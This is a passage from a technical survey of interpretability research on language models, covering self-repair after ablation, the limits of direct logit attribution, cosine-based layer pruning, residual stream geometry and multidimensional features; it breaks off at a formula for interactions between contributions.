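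The experiments used Pythia-1B (2023) on a million tokens, and several other models on similar or smaller amounts of text. When many of the heads in later layers were removed, the rest of the model partly compensated, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, the model predicted the correct word better without the head. For some heads, there was no clear relation between their direct contribution to the output and the effect of removing them.

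Part of the repair came from the final normalisation, without any other component reacting. On the tokens where heads had their largest attributions, the change in scale offset about 30% of the attribution on average, though Rushing and Nanda regard this figure as only a rough indication. For one head in Pythia-160M, the scale shrank on 91% of such tokens when they replaced the head's output with one from other text, on 99% when they used the average output, and on all of them when they used zeros. They therefore recommend either not ablating with zeros or holding the normalisation fixed.

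Another part of the self-repair came from a few neurons in the last feed-forward sublayer that normally counteract the head and do so less once it is removed. In Llama 7B (2023), which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron restored at least 10% of one head's attribution in over 40% of cases, but the neuron responsible varied between prompts. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

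### Hidden backups or constant opposition?

The best-known case of self-repair comes from GPT-2 Small. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three heads copy the name "Mary" to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that the logit of "Mary" normally exceeds that of "John" by 2.57. Removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads make up for their absence. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head separately.

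Gong and colleagues proved that no score based only on a component's own behaviour in the intact model can always identify such backups, because a completely inactive backup and an irrelevant component can look the same. Their method instead measures how much the effect of ablating a head grows once the three main heads are removed. It ranked a backup above a non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Comparing each head's direct logit attribution before and after the removal did even better, at 97%, but requires knowing which two names to compare.

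*Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this case to two heads that suppress the predicted name. These heads were already suppressing the name in response to the signal from the three main heads, and they suppress it less when that signal disappears.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works in this way. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the difference between the two answers. Instead of deleting these neurons, Ahmad and colleagues moved their activations step by step from the values for a statement towards those for a version with the opposite truth value. They then measured the contribution $E$ of 81 later neurons and other fixed output directions to the answer:

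$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma \lambda ,$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model, 0 halfway and −1 after a complete swap. A negative slope $\gamma$ means that the later component works against the signal.

The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81, and negative for 52 of those 68. Lines fitted to three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the contributions at two values in between, explaining 65 to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A backup that switched on only past a threshold would not follow a straight line.

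Under this formula, the last two rows of the toy table look much more alike. With $\gamma = -0.7$, a component with $a = 0$ goes from −0.7 to 0 as $\lambda$ falls from 1 to 0, and one with $a = 0.7$ goes from 0 to 0.7. Both respond to the signal in the same way, but the second appears inactive in the intact model because its two influences cancel. A component can therefore look like a hidden backup without having any mechanism that detects damage.

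The evidence comes mainly from one task. Ahmad and colleagues also selected the 81 directions for promoting or suppressing words related to truth and falsehood, so opposition may be less common among other components. In GPT-2 Small's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line with a negative slope. They attribute at most 4.5% of the reactions they checked to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures are compatible, because replacing an activation with one from a similar statement may shorten the representation less than removing it does.

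### Does self-repair weaken in larger models?

Self-repair offset less of the damage in larger models when Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared six Pythia models on the name task. These models, released in 2023, were trained on the same text in the same order. Gupta and colleagues removed heads that supported the correct name and split the result into

$$H = D - R - B - N .$$

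Here $H$ is the fall in the margin between the two names and $D$ is the attribution of the removed heads. $R$ is the gain from heads that now suppress the correct name less, $B$ is the change in all other components' attributions, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads led to 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from weaker suppression, 0.51 from other components and 0.14 from normalisation.

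To compare the Pythia models fairly, they removed heads with a combined attribution of about 0.8 from each one. In another test, they also held the suppressing heads and the main backup heads at their normal outputs, so that these heads could not react to the removal.

| Model | Attribution removed | Fall in the margin | Fall when these heads could not react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.728 |
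| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | −0.226 | 0.815 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | −0.027 | 0.464 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 1.770 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.829 | 0.561 | 0.905 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 1.018 |

The margin grew slightly in the three smaller models and fell by about two thirds of the removed attribution in the two largest. One reason is that the smallest model normally suppresses the correct name much more than the largest does, by about 25% of the margin compared with 5%, so its margin can gain more when that suppression weakens.

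But later components in the large models still react to the removal. When the backup and suppressing heads could not adjust, the three largest models lost more than the direct attribution of the removed heads. Direct attribution predicts the effect of removal better in these models partly because the reactions offset less of the loss.

A similar trend appeared in OPT, a model family from 2022, and when Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of the selected heads with only 4 bits of precision. These results come from one simple task with one training run per Pythia model, so they may not hold for other tasks or much larger models.

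### When later components erase earlier ones

Components can also cancel each other when nobody has damaged the model. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that some components clear space in the residual stream by deleting what earlier ones wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a model with four layers. They tracked the output $z$ of one head in the first layer by computing how much of it was still in the representation $x$:

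$$\frac{x \cdot z}{\lVert z \rVert^2} .$$

This ratio was about 1 right after the head wrote its output, stayed near 1 through the second layer, and fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention sublayer. Six of the eight heads in that sublayer wrote in the opposite direction, together removing a median of 91% of the output. When Janiak and colleagues hid the first head's output from the value inputs of these six heads, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the six heads were responding to that output.

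When later heads erase what an earlier head wrote, direct logit attribution counts the writing and the erasing as separate influences on the prediction. Over 30 texts, the attributions of the earlier head and of the heads that erased its output had a correlation of −0.70. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the earlier head appeared to favour "bottom" over "top". But its attribution hardly changed when its input came from unrelated text, so it could not have been using the prompt to choose between them. The attributions of the four heads that scored highest on the test prompts changed a great deal when those heads received unrelated text.

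That model is tiny, but layers in larger models also partly cancel each other's outputs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found this between neighbouring layers in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2. The average cosine between their outputs was about −0.2. The paper found no such pattern in GPT-2 or the Phi models. In OLMo 7B (2024), the pattern was absent early in training and developed later, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

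One experiment tested whether a layer's output causes the next layer to oppose it, or write in the opposite direction, by changing how much of that output the next layer of Llama 3.1 8B (2024) received. The next layer opposed a doubled output more strongly, and its opposition grew nearly linearly with the amount it received. When the output was removed completely, the next layer sometimes wrote in the same direction as the missing vector. The same reaction that erases a layer's contribution in normal use can therefore look like repair after that layer is ablated.

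Patrawala and colleagues estimated from derivatives that the next layer cancels some of the main directions in a layer's output almost completely and strengthens others by about half. They suggest that a layer adds several possible interpretations and the next layer removes those that do not fit the context, but they did not test this. A middle layer's high attribution may therefore largely reflect content that the next layer removes.

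### Large attributions that cancel

This cancellation is considerable when many components are combined. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) added up the attributions of all neurons and attention channels in 18 models. The contributions against the predicted token were typically seven times as large as the net support for it. For example, contributions of +8 and −7 would leave a net support of 1. If both signs count as part of the explanation, accounting for one prediction would take thousands of components.

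Oskin instead compared the signed contributions with the net total. By this measure, 53 components supplied 90% of a typical prediction in a model with the architecture of GPT-2 Small. Removing 13 of them changed the answer, while removing 13 random ones did not. The model still produced the same token when Oskin kept only 8 components at the position where the prediction was made and set every other neuron and attention channel there to zero. Keeping 8 random components never produced that token in 115 predictions. In twelve models trained by others, between 2 and 16 components were enough. The other positions kept working normally, however, so these figures do not mean that a model could run on eight components.

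### When direct attribution is dependable

Direct attribution works best for components near the output, where fewer later components can react to a removal or erase what was written. In Chinchilla, it agreed well with ablation only in the late layers. Oskin found that a vector written before the second layer keeps about a tenth of its direction by the end, while one written in the last third keeps up to eight tenths. Confidence neurons and heads whose removal changes the scale a lot are exceptions.

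Comparing two logits also helps. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), which measured the difference between two answers' logits, the attributions of single heads agreed closely with the effects of ablating them. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses such differences more cautiously, only to rank heads before testing them. A ranking can be useful even if the amounts are wrong, but it does not establish how many components to select. In *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of models that find mathematical formulas, direct attribution selected many more components than patching did, with no obvious cut-off.

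Ablation can then show which of the highly ranked components matter. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) scored each head by how much the information it reads from the passage containing the answer raises the answer's logit. In most of the models, replacing the 50 highest-scoring heads' outputs with their averages reduced the retrieval score to almost zero. Ablating heads that drew mainly on other parts of the text did not harm retrieval, even though these heads also raised the answer's logit considerably.

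An ablation that has no effect is harder to interpret, since another component may have taken over the ablated component's role, or one that normally counteracts it may now do so less. To check, one can record how the attributions of later components change, or hold those components at their normal outputs. Whether an ablation shows an effect also depends on the outcome measured. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) notes that GPT-2 Small gets 0% of the paper's arithmetic problems right, so no ablation can lower its accuracy, but the probability of the right answer can still fall.

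The same study compared two implementations of head ablation in GPT-2 Small, which intervened at different points in the attention sublayer. Across heads, the measured effects had a correlation of only 0.06, and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common. One implementation was wrong, so before using an ablation to check an attribution, one should make sure that it removes exactly the vector that the attribution describes.

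## Can the size or angle of a layer's update show how much the layer matters?

Measuring how much worse a model performs without each layer takes a separate run per layer, whereas a single ordinary run gives the length and angle of every layer's update. Engineers who shrink models by deleting layers (pruning) have therefore often used the angle to choose which layers to delete. Their work tests at large scale whether simple geometry identifies the layers that a model depends on.

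### The cosine score

The usual score compares the representation before a layer, $x_{l-1}$, with the one after it, $x_l$:

$$S_l = 1 - \text{average of } \cos(x_{l-1}, x_l),$$

where the average runs over all tokens in a sample of text. A layer that changes nothing scores 0, and deleting it would do no harm. The method assumes that a layer with a score close to 0 also matters little. *Drop-Then-Recovery* (2026), a study of pruning in robot-control models, describes the score as a standard baseline. A variant compares the representations before and after a block of neighbouring layers, and deletes the block with the smallest angle.

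The score depends on both the norm ratio and the cosine of the update. If the update's length is $r$ times the length of the input, and its cosine with the input is $c$, then

$$\cos(x_{l-1}, x_l) = \frac{1 + rc}{\sqrt{1 + 2rc + r^2}} .$$

For an input of (10, 0), this gives the following scores.

| Update | Norm ratio $r$ | Cosine $c$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.005 |
| (0, 5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.106 |
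| (10, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last update doubles the vector but scores 0, because the direction stays the same. In a model with RMSNorm, the next layer would receive the same normalised input with or without this update. But the doubling would halve the norm ratio of every later update, so those updates would turn the vector less.

### A tiny update on which everything depends

*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte et al., 2026) proves that a layer can be essential even when its score is close to zero. For any labelled dataset without repeated inputs, and any small positive number ε, the paper constructs a Transformer that classifies every input correctly and whose lowest-scoring layer has a score of ε. Removing that layer lowers the accuracy to zero.

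The simplest version of their proof uses three layers, and the correct answer is always class A. The model chooses A if the first number in the final representation is larger than the second, and B otherwise. With one choice of numbers, it works like this:

| Step | Update | Representation | Score | Without layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | | (0, 1, 0) | | (0, 1, 0) |
| Layer 1 | (0, 0, 10) | (0, 1, 10) | 0.90 | (0, 1, 10) |
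| Layer 2 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 10) | 0.005 | |
| Layer 3 | (10, 0, −10) | (11, 1, 0) | 0.89 | (0, 1, 0) |

Layer 3 adds ten times the first number to that number, so the 1 from layer 2 becomes 11. Without layer 2, layer 3 has nothing to amplify, and the model outputs B. Layers 1 and 3 score high mainly because layer 1 writes a large value to the third coordinate and layer 3 removes it, although the output never uses that coordinate. Replacing the 10 with a large enough number can bring layer 2's score as close to 0 as we like.

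The proof requires only that later layers amplify a small change and that other layers make large changes that are irrelevant to the task. Hinostroza and colleagues think both can occur in trained models, but a model with hand-picked weights can't show how often they do.

### How well does the score predict lost accuracy?

To find out, they removed single layers from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo, three models from 2023 and 2024, and tested the models on ten datasets. The correlation between a layer's score and the change in accuracy was −0.46 for Pythia, −0.23 for Mistral and −0.15 for OLMo. The correlations are negative, as expected, since removing a high-scoring layer should lower accuracy more. But the score explains only about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation in accuracy change.

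These figures cover the 28 middle layers of each model. Hinostroza and colleagues left out the first two and last two layers because they are obviously important and behave as outliers. Including them might well have raised the correlations, so the result mainly concerns differences among the middle layers, which are also the layers someone pruning a model has to choose between.

OLMo's layer 16 comes close to the case the theorem describes. Its cosine score is very low, but removing it lowers accuracy by an average of 66% across the ten datasets and leaves the model no better than guessing on a set of difficult science questions.

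Hinostroza and colleagues also report that the cosine score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases, but the correlations are better evidence. A random ranking of 28 layers would misplace a given layer 27 times out of 28, or 96.4% of the time, so almost any imperfect score would look bad by this standard. Where removing several layers barely affects accuracy, their "true" order is also partly noise. By a more lenient count, which ignores small errors, the score was wrong in 53.6% of cases, though this figure would also need to be compared with chance.

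The score also hardly varies between datasets, while the effect of removing a layer varies a lot. Removing OLMo's layer 14 reduced accuracy by about 41% on mathematical problems but by about 1% on programming instructions. Removing Mistral's layer 23 improved accuracy on the same mathematical problems by about 25% and lowered it on the programming instructions by about 6%. A score that measures only how far a layer turns its input can't reflect such differences unless the layer turns the two tasks' inputs by different amounts.

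The way layers are chosen for pruning has affected conclusions about how models work. Gromov and colleagues pruned layers by angle and found that performance on reasoning tasks fell almost immediately, which suggested that reasoning needs all the layers. Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3 8B (2024), but chose layers by their effect on accuracy. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, stayed above 75% after 22% of the layers were removed. On school mathematics, however, the model could lose only about two layers without much harm.

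### What removing a layer measures

Accuracy after removing a layer is also an imperfect measure of how much the layer matters. Later layers receive inputs that did not occur in training, so some of the drop in accuracy comes from this mismatch rather than from losing what the layer computed. Self-repair can reduce the drop, making the layer seem less important than it is.

Hinostroza and colleagues also fine-tuned the pruned models briefly and scored them from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect). With a quarter of the layers removed, models pruned by accuracy scored 60.5 and those pruned by cosine scored 59.6, and even deleting layers at random was competitive. Fine-tuning had therefore repaired much of the damage that distinguished the methods. With half the layers removed, the scores were 42.2 for accuracy, 31.2 for cosine and 20.5 for random choice. The cosine score is therefore useful for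 identifying layers a model can do without, but less so than a direct test.

A layer's importance also depends on which other layers are present, and a fixed list of scores, whether from angles or from removals, cannot describe this dependence. When Hinostroza and colleagues deleted the eight least important layers of Mistral all at once, accuracy on the mathematical problems was 0.22. When they deleted one layer at a time and measured the importance of the remaining layers again after each deletion, it was 0.44.

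### Why later updates look small

In a pre-norm model, later updates look small because the residual stream grows. Sublayer inputs are normalised, so at initialisation all sublayers add vectors of about the same expected length. If each layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the earlier ones, the total has length $\sqrt{k}$ after $k$ layers, and the next update has a norm ratio of $1/\sqrt{k}$.

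| Earlier updates | Length of the total | Norm ratio of the next update | Its cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.293 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.106 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.030 |
| 64 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.008 |

Every layer writes a vector of the same length in a new direction, but later layers get much lower scores. Training could compensate by giving later layers larger weights, but most training runs use weight decay, which discourages large weights.

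In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured the norms of the residual stream and the sublayer outputs in Llama 3.1 70B (2024) on ten school mathematics problems. The residual stream grew rapidly with depth, and the sublayer outputs grew more slowly. The ratio of output norm to residual norm stayed fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers, instead of declining smoothly as in the table.

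The cosine between a layer's update and its input changed at about the same depth. It was mostly positive in the early layers, then largely negative for the rest of the first half, which suggests that these later layers remove some existing content. From the middle onwards it was positive, so the layers mostly strengthened existing content. Csordás and colleagues caution that this cosine misses part of what a layer does. If a layer erases an old feature and writes a new one at right angles to the input, only the erasure affects the sign.

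### Less important for what?

They then tested whether the later layers really matter less. They skipped one layer and measured how much the update of each later layer changed:

$$\frac{\lVert u_j - \bar u_j \rVert}{\lVert u_j \rVert} ,$$

where $u_j$ is the normal update of layer $j$ and $\bar u_j$ is its update after the skip. They took the largest change over all tokens and prompts, because some computations may happen only rarely.

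Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly changed what later layers wrote. Skipping one in the second half had much less influence on other layers, but it affected the model's current prediction about as much as skipping one in the first half did. Skipping a second-half layer only at earlier tokens had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top.

The drop in norm ratio therefore coincides with a change in what the layers do. The later layers seem to adjust the prediction for the current token, each fairly independently, and write little that other layers or later tokens depend on. They can still matter for the prediction itself, even though their updates are small. When Csordás and colleagues passed intermediate representations through the output weights, the resulting predictions began to approach the model's final prediction at about the depth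 where the norm ratio drops.

Nishikawa and colleagues suppressed attention in Pythia-410M and defined each token's critical depth as the earliest layer from which suppression no longer changes the prediction by more than a set tolerance. Critical depth varied across tokens, even within a single prompt. An average over tokens, such as the cosine score, would hide these differences.

### How much redundancy comes from addition alone?

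Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, asked how many distinct states a representation passes through on its way through a model. They measured the similarity $s_{l,m}$ between the representations after layers $l$ and $m$ by CKA, which compares how two sets of representations arrange the same inputs. For a model with $L$ layers, their formula for the effective depth simplifies to

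$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{l,m} s_{l,m}} .$$

If all layers have identical representations, every similarity is 1 and the effective depth is 1. If the representations are completely unrelated, only the $L$ comparisons of a layer with itself give a similarity of 1, and the effective depth is $L$.

Now suppose that all layers write updates that vary equally across inputs but are uncorrelated with one another. Gahtan and colleagues call these orthogonal updates. The representation after layer $m$ still contains everything from the first $l$ layers, and the CKA between the two works out as $l/m$ for $l < m$. Adding up all the pairs gives

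$$\sum_{l,m} s_{l,m} = L + 2\sum_{m=2}^{L} \sum_{l=1}^{m-1} \frac{l}{m} = \frac{L(L+1)}{2}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2L}{L+1} .$$

The effective depth is always less than 2. In a 64-layer model of this kind, it is 1.97, and the representations after the last two layers have a similarity of 63/64, or about 0.98. The late layers look redundant even though no two layers write related content.

Gahtan and colleagues then measured sixteen language models on 10,000 web passages. Fifteen had an effective depth 20 to 44% below this reference value. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, has 64 layers and an effective depth of 1.34. The exception was Gemma-3-12B, which has very long vectors at the first token. Its effective depth also fell below the reference once all token vectors had the same length.

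The additional redundancy comes mainly from correlations between updates. All sixteen models were below a reference that used their actual update sizes, but above one that also included the measured similarities between updates.

Training had little effect on effective depth. In OLMo-2-7B, it was 3.7% of the number of layers, compared with 3.6% for the same architecture with random weights. Across the models tested this way, the trained and random percentages never differed by more than 1.8 points. A low effective depth therefore doesn't mean that a trained model wastes most of its layers. Within the Qwen3.5 family, models with a lower effective depth relative to their size did better on two knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, but those models were also larger.

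The cosine score compares only neighbouring layers, but accumulation lowers it in the same way. A late layer's low score is therefore weak evidence that the layer is dispensable. The evidence would be stronger if the score were also clearly lower than the same layer's score in a model with the same architecture and random weights.

### Angles between late representations

The evidence for angles is stronger when they are used to study what the model will predict. *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) compared pairs of tokens from Wikipedia in three models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For each layer, the paper correlated the distance between the two tokens' representations with the difference between the model's next-token predictions at those positions.

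For pairs of different words, angles were unrelated to predictions in the early layers, but in roughly the last third of each model, a larger angle went with a larger difference in predictions. Ordinary distance, which also depends on the vectors' lengths, showed no such relationship, and in some layers a larger distance went with a smaller difference in predictions. Distance and angle can disagree because, for example, (1, 0) is 9 away from (10, 0), which has the same direction, but only 1.41 away from (0, 1), which is at a right angle to it. When the compared tokens were all full stops at the ends of sentences, both angle and distance tracked differences in predictions more closely in deeper layers. Length therefore seems to vary mostly with the kind of token, in ways that have little to do with the prediction.

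Haim and McNamee tested this with 144 prompts that asked, for instance, which month comes two months after May. At the last token, they replaced the representation's direction with the average direction for another answer and kept its length. In the last third of the layers, this shifted the model towards the other answer. Similar changes to direction at the input words had little effect in any layer. Replacing only the length with the average for another answer had almost no effect anywhere. Two similar tasks, with weekdays and clock times, gave the same pattern.

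The test of length is less informative than the test of direction. All three models use RMSNorm, so rescaling the representation after the last layer cannot change the prediction. Rescaling it in earlier layers could, but the average lengths for "June" and "July" answers are probably close, since the prompts are almost identical. A larger change in length might have had an effect.

The angles Haim and McNamee measured also differ from those in Mickus and Vázquez's translation experiments, because they are between whole representations rather than between a contribution and the total it belongs to. Haim and McNamee's results show that the direction of a late representation matters, but they do not establish that a component's angle to that representation shows what the component does.

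### Relative or absolute length?

A comparison in *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) is closer to the measures for contributions. It uses sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of directions so that each representation is approximately a sum of a few of them. The paper compares how well the dot product and the cosine of a representation $x$ and one such direction $d$ predict the effect of removing $d$ from $x$.

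Since $d$ has length 1, the removed part has length $|x \cdot d|$. Its norm ratio and its cosine with the total both equal $|\cos(x, d)|$. The test therefore compares an absolute length with a relative one.

| Representation | Length | Cosine with $d$ | Dot product with $d$ | Turn when $d$ is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 30° |
| B | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 5.7° |

The removal changes A's direction far more than B's, and a model with RMSNorm depends mostly on the direction of a representation. Judged by dot product, however, the removal should affect B more.

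For each learned direction, Naihin and Stambler calculated whether cosine similarity or the dot product correlated better across tokens with the change in the model's predictions when that direction's component was removed. The removed length always equals the size of the dot product, which if anything favours the dot product in this test. In Qwen3-8B, cosine similarity correlated better for about 44% of directions at layer 9, 65% at layer 18 and 78% at layer 27. In three models with full layer normalisation, however, it correlated better for about 90% of directions in shallow layers and only 40 to 57% in deep ones. Naihin and Stambler suggest that subtracting the mean preserves some information related to length, but they haven't tested this.

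Much of cosine's advantage comes from comparing tokens whose vectors have very different lengths. Among tokens with vectors of similar length, cosine did better only 40 to 70% of the time. This is partly expected, because the two scores are nearly proportional when the lengths are nearly equal. The percentages show only which score predicted the effects better, not whether either predicted them well.

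Another experiment replaced the direction of a token's vector with a random one, or multiplied the vector's length by factors between 0.5 and 5. Changing the direction affected predictions 2.2 times as much as changing the length at layer 9, 3.5 times as much at layer 18 and 11.6 times as much at layer 27. Length probably has a relatively large effect at layer 9 because many layers still follow, and the length determines how far their updates can turn the vector.

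### Choosing a measure for the question

The cosine score is a reasonable first choice for pruning a model that has to do many different tasks. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama 3 8B and averaged the pruned model's accuracy over eight benchmarks. The table shows the results without fine-tuning.

| How the layers were chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No layers removed | 70.0 |
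| Accuracy on a mixture of all eight benchmarks | 65.0 |
| Cosine score | 60.1 |
| Estimated change in loss, from gradients | 56.1 |
| Accuracy on general web text | 50.2 |
| Perplexity | 47.1 |

Choosing layers to prune by cosine score gave a result of about 60 regardless of the text used to calculate the score. Pruning this way took about 9 minutes on average, compared with 4.6 hours when choosing by accuracy. Choosing by accuracy did better only with suitable test data.

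The score and the norm ratio are both too crude to explain a particular behaviour. In the first half of a model, later layers can amplify a small update. In the second half, a small update is less likely to matter to other layers and later tokens, but the current prediction may still depend on it. Finding out whether a layer matters for a particular task requires intervening on the layer while the model performs that task.

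In about the last third of a model, the angle between two inputs' representations helps show whether the inputs lead to similar predictions. Relative length predicts the effect of removing a direction better than absolute length does in the middle and later layers of Qwen3-8B, but not at layer 9. The length of a whole representation provides little information about the prediction in late layers, though in early layers it still affects how strongly later updates can change the result.

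## What would an account based on high-dimensional relationships contain?

Mickus and Vázquez concluded that linear decompositions must explain models through high-dimensional relationships between vectors, but they did not specify any. Testing this idea requires relationships that can be measured, and there are at least four possibilities. A contribution may matter because it matches the weights of a later component. A feature may occupy several dimensions. Two contributions may have an effect only in combination. Some patterns appear only when one compares a component's outputs across many inputs. Two contributions with the same norm ratio and cosine can differ in all these respects.

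### Does a later component read what an earlier one wrote?

A head with 64-number queries can read at most 64 directions of the residual stream. Let the columns of $U$ be directions of length 1, at right angles to one another, that span what the head reads. The share of a contribution $z$ that the head can read is then

$$\text{match}(z) = \frac{\lVert U^{\top} z \rVert^2}{\lVert z \rVert^2} .$$

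The match ranges from 0 to 1. If a head reads only the last two of three coordinates, the contribution (4, 0, 3) has a match of 9/25 = 0.36. In GPT-2 Small, a random vector would have an average match of 64/768, or about 0.08.

The projection kernel of Yamagiwa and colleagues applies this idea to everything that an earlier head could write. With $U_w$ for the directions the earlier head writes to and $U_r$ for those the later head reads, it is

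$$\text{PK} = \lVert U_w^{\top} U_r \rVert_F^2 ,$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

The average of 5.3 for random directions in GPT-2 Small has a standard deviation of about 0.11, so an overlap of 6 would be very unlikely by chance. But even the trained weights that came closest to this distribution varied more than it predicts, so the distribution is a reference point rather than a strict significance test.

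Yamagiwa and colleagues tested whether high overlaps identify the 36 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads that researchers had linked to the name-completion task. They scored each ranking of the heads by the area under its precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect and a random order would get roughly 0.25. The kernel averaged 0.40, compared with 0.27 for Elhage and colleagues' older composition score. The kernel also scored higher in BLOOM-560M (0.27 against 0.14) and Qwen2-0.5B (0.25 against 0.19). All three models are small, and the method leaves out the feed-forward sublayers.

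A later component may read a feature even when its overlap with that feature is low. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the directions in which a model writes and reads a feature can be almost at right angles. For example, if one component writes (1, 0.1) and a later one reads with the weights (0, 10), the two vectors have a dot product of 1, although their cosine is only 0.10 and its square only 0.01. Vectors with lengths close to 1 can't combine such a low cosine with a dot product of 1. We therefore need the size of a component's weights, as well as their direction, to work out what it receives.

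The match was very informative in a study of arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used interventions to find a 16-dimensional subspace that holds the result of an addition such as 6 + 8. They then looked for neurons in the feed-forward sublayer of layer 18 that write to this subspace. Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the sublayer, had output vectors whose projection onto the subspace was more than 0.4 times the vector's full length. This means their match was above 0.16, while the average for random vectors is 0.004.

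Setting these 28 neurons to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. When Feucht and colleagues instead set all the other neurons in the sublayer to zero, accuracy was still 86%. Here the researchers could use the direction in which each neuron writes to identify the neurons that matter, because they compared it with a subspace they had already shown to affect the answer.

### Features that need several dimensions

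*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. Suppose a component writes the day as a point on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). Tuesday is then at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78).

If the rest of the representation is (0, 0, 2), the component's norm ratio is 0.45, its cosine with the total is 0.45 and its importance score is 0.2. These numbers are the same for all seven days. Reading only the first coordinate doesn't identify the day either, because it has the same value for Tuesday and Sunday, for Wednesday and Saturday, and for Thursday and Friday. A slightly rotated direction would give seven different values, but some days from opposite sides of the circle would have adjacent values.

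To distinguish a truly two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional features, Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible only if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude are roughly independent, so they can count as two features. A dog's breed splits into parts that never occur together, one for each breed. The circle does not split in either way, because its first coordinate restricts the second to at most two values.

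Real data fit these definitions only approximately, so the study scored how close each candidate came to being splittable. Among 1,000 candidates in GPT-2, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also use the circles. For prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Engels and colleagues replaced the starting day's position on the circle and set the rest of that token's representation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole representation.

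Other features lie on more complicated curves. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the current line already contains. A single direction explains 98.5% of the variation in this count. But the average representations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance takes six dimensions.

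A curve helps because 150 clearly separated points on a line would need vectors of very different lengths, and normalisation would remove much of that difference. On a curve, the points can be far apart even when their vectors have similar lengths.

In the first layer, each important head writes almost along a straight line, and the curve appears only when the model adds their outputs. The five main heads in this layer explain 93% of the variation in the count, and eleven heads from the first two layers explain 97%. The sum of the heads' outputs is therefore easier to interpret than any single output.

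The same model also shows why it matters how well a direction matches the component that reads it. To detect that a line is nearly full, the model compares the current character count with the width of earlier lines. In the residual stream, the directions for count and width have a cosine of at most about 0.25. After certain heads apply their query and key weights, the direction for each count is almost perfectly aligned with the direction for a slightly larger width. These heads therefore attend strongly to the previous line break when only a few characters remain.

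In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) prove that if cosine reflects distance between nearby values, then the length of a path along such a curve is proportional to the length of the corresponding path through the values. In GPT-2 Small, the order of twentieth-century years along their curve matched calendar order with a rank correlation above 0.99. But cosine can be a misleading measure of distance between points that are far apart. On the character-counting curve, it falls below zero as two counts move apart and then becomes positive again.

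Some quantities need few dimensions. In three models, *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) found that one direction captures over 90% of the variance for the depth of nested brackets in the middle and late layers, while the size of a number needs four or five. Researchers therefore need to measure the number of dimensions for each feature. A feature can also need at least two dimensions because the best direction for reading its value can turn as the value changes, as *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes.

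### Contributions that only work together

Let $r$ be a sum that includes the contributions $a$ and $b$, and let $f(r)$ be some result, such as a neuron's output or a logit. The interaction between the two is

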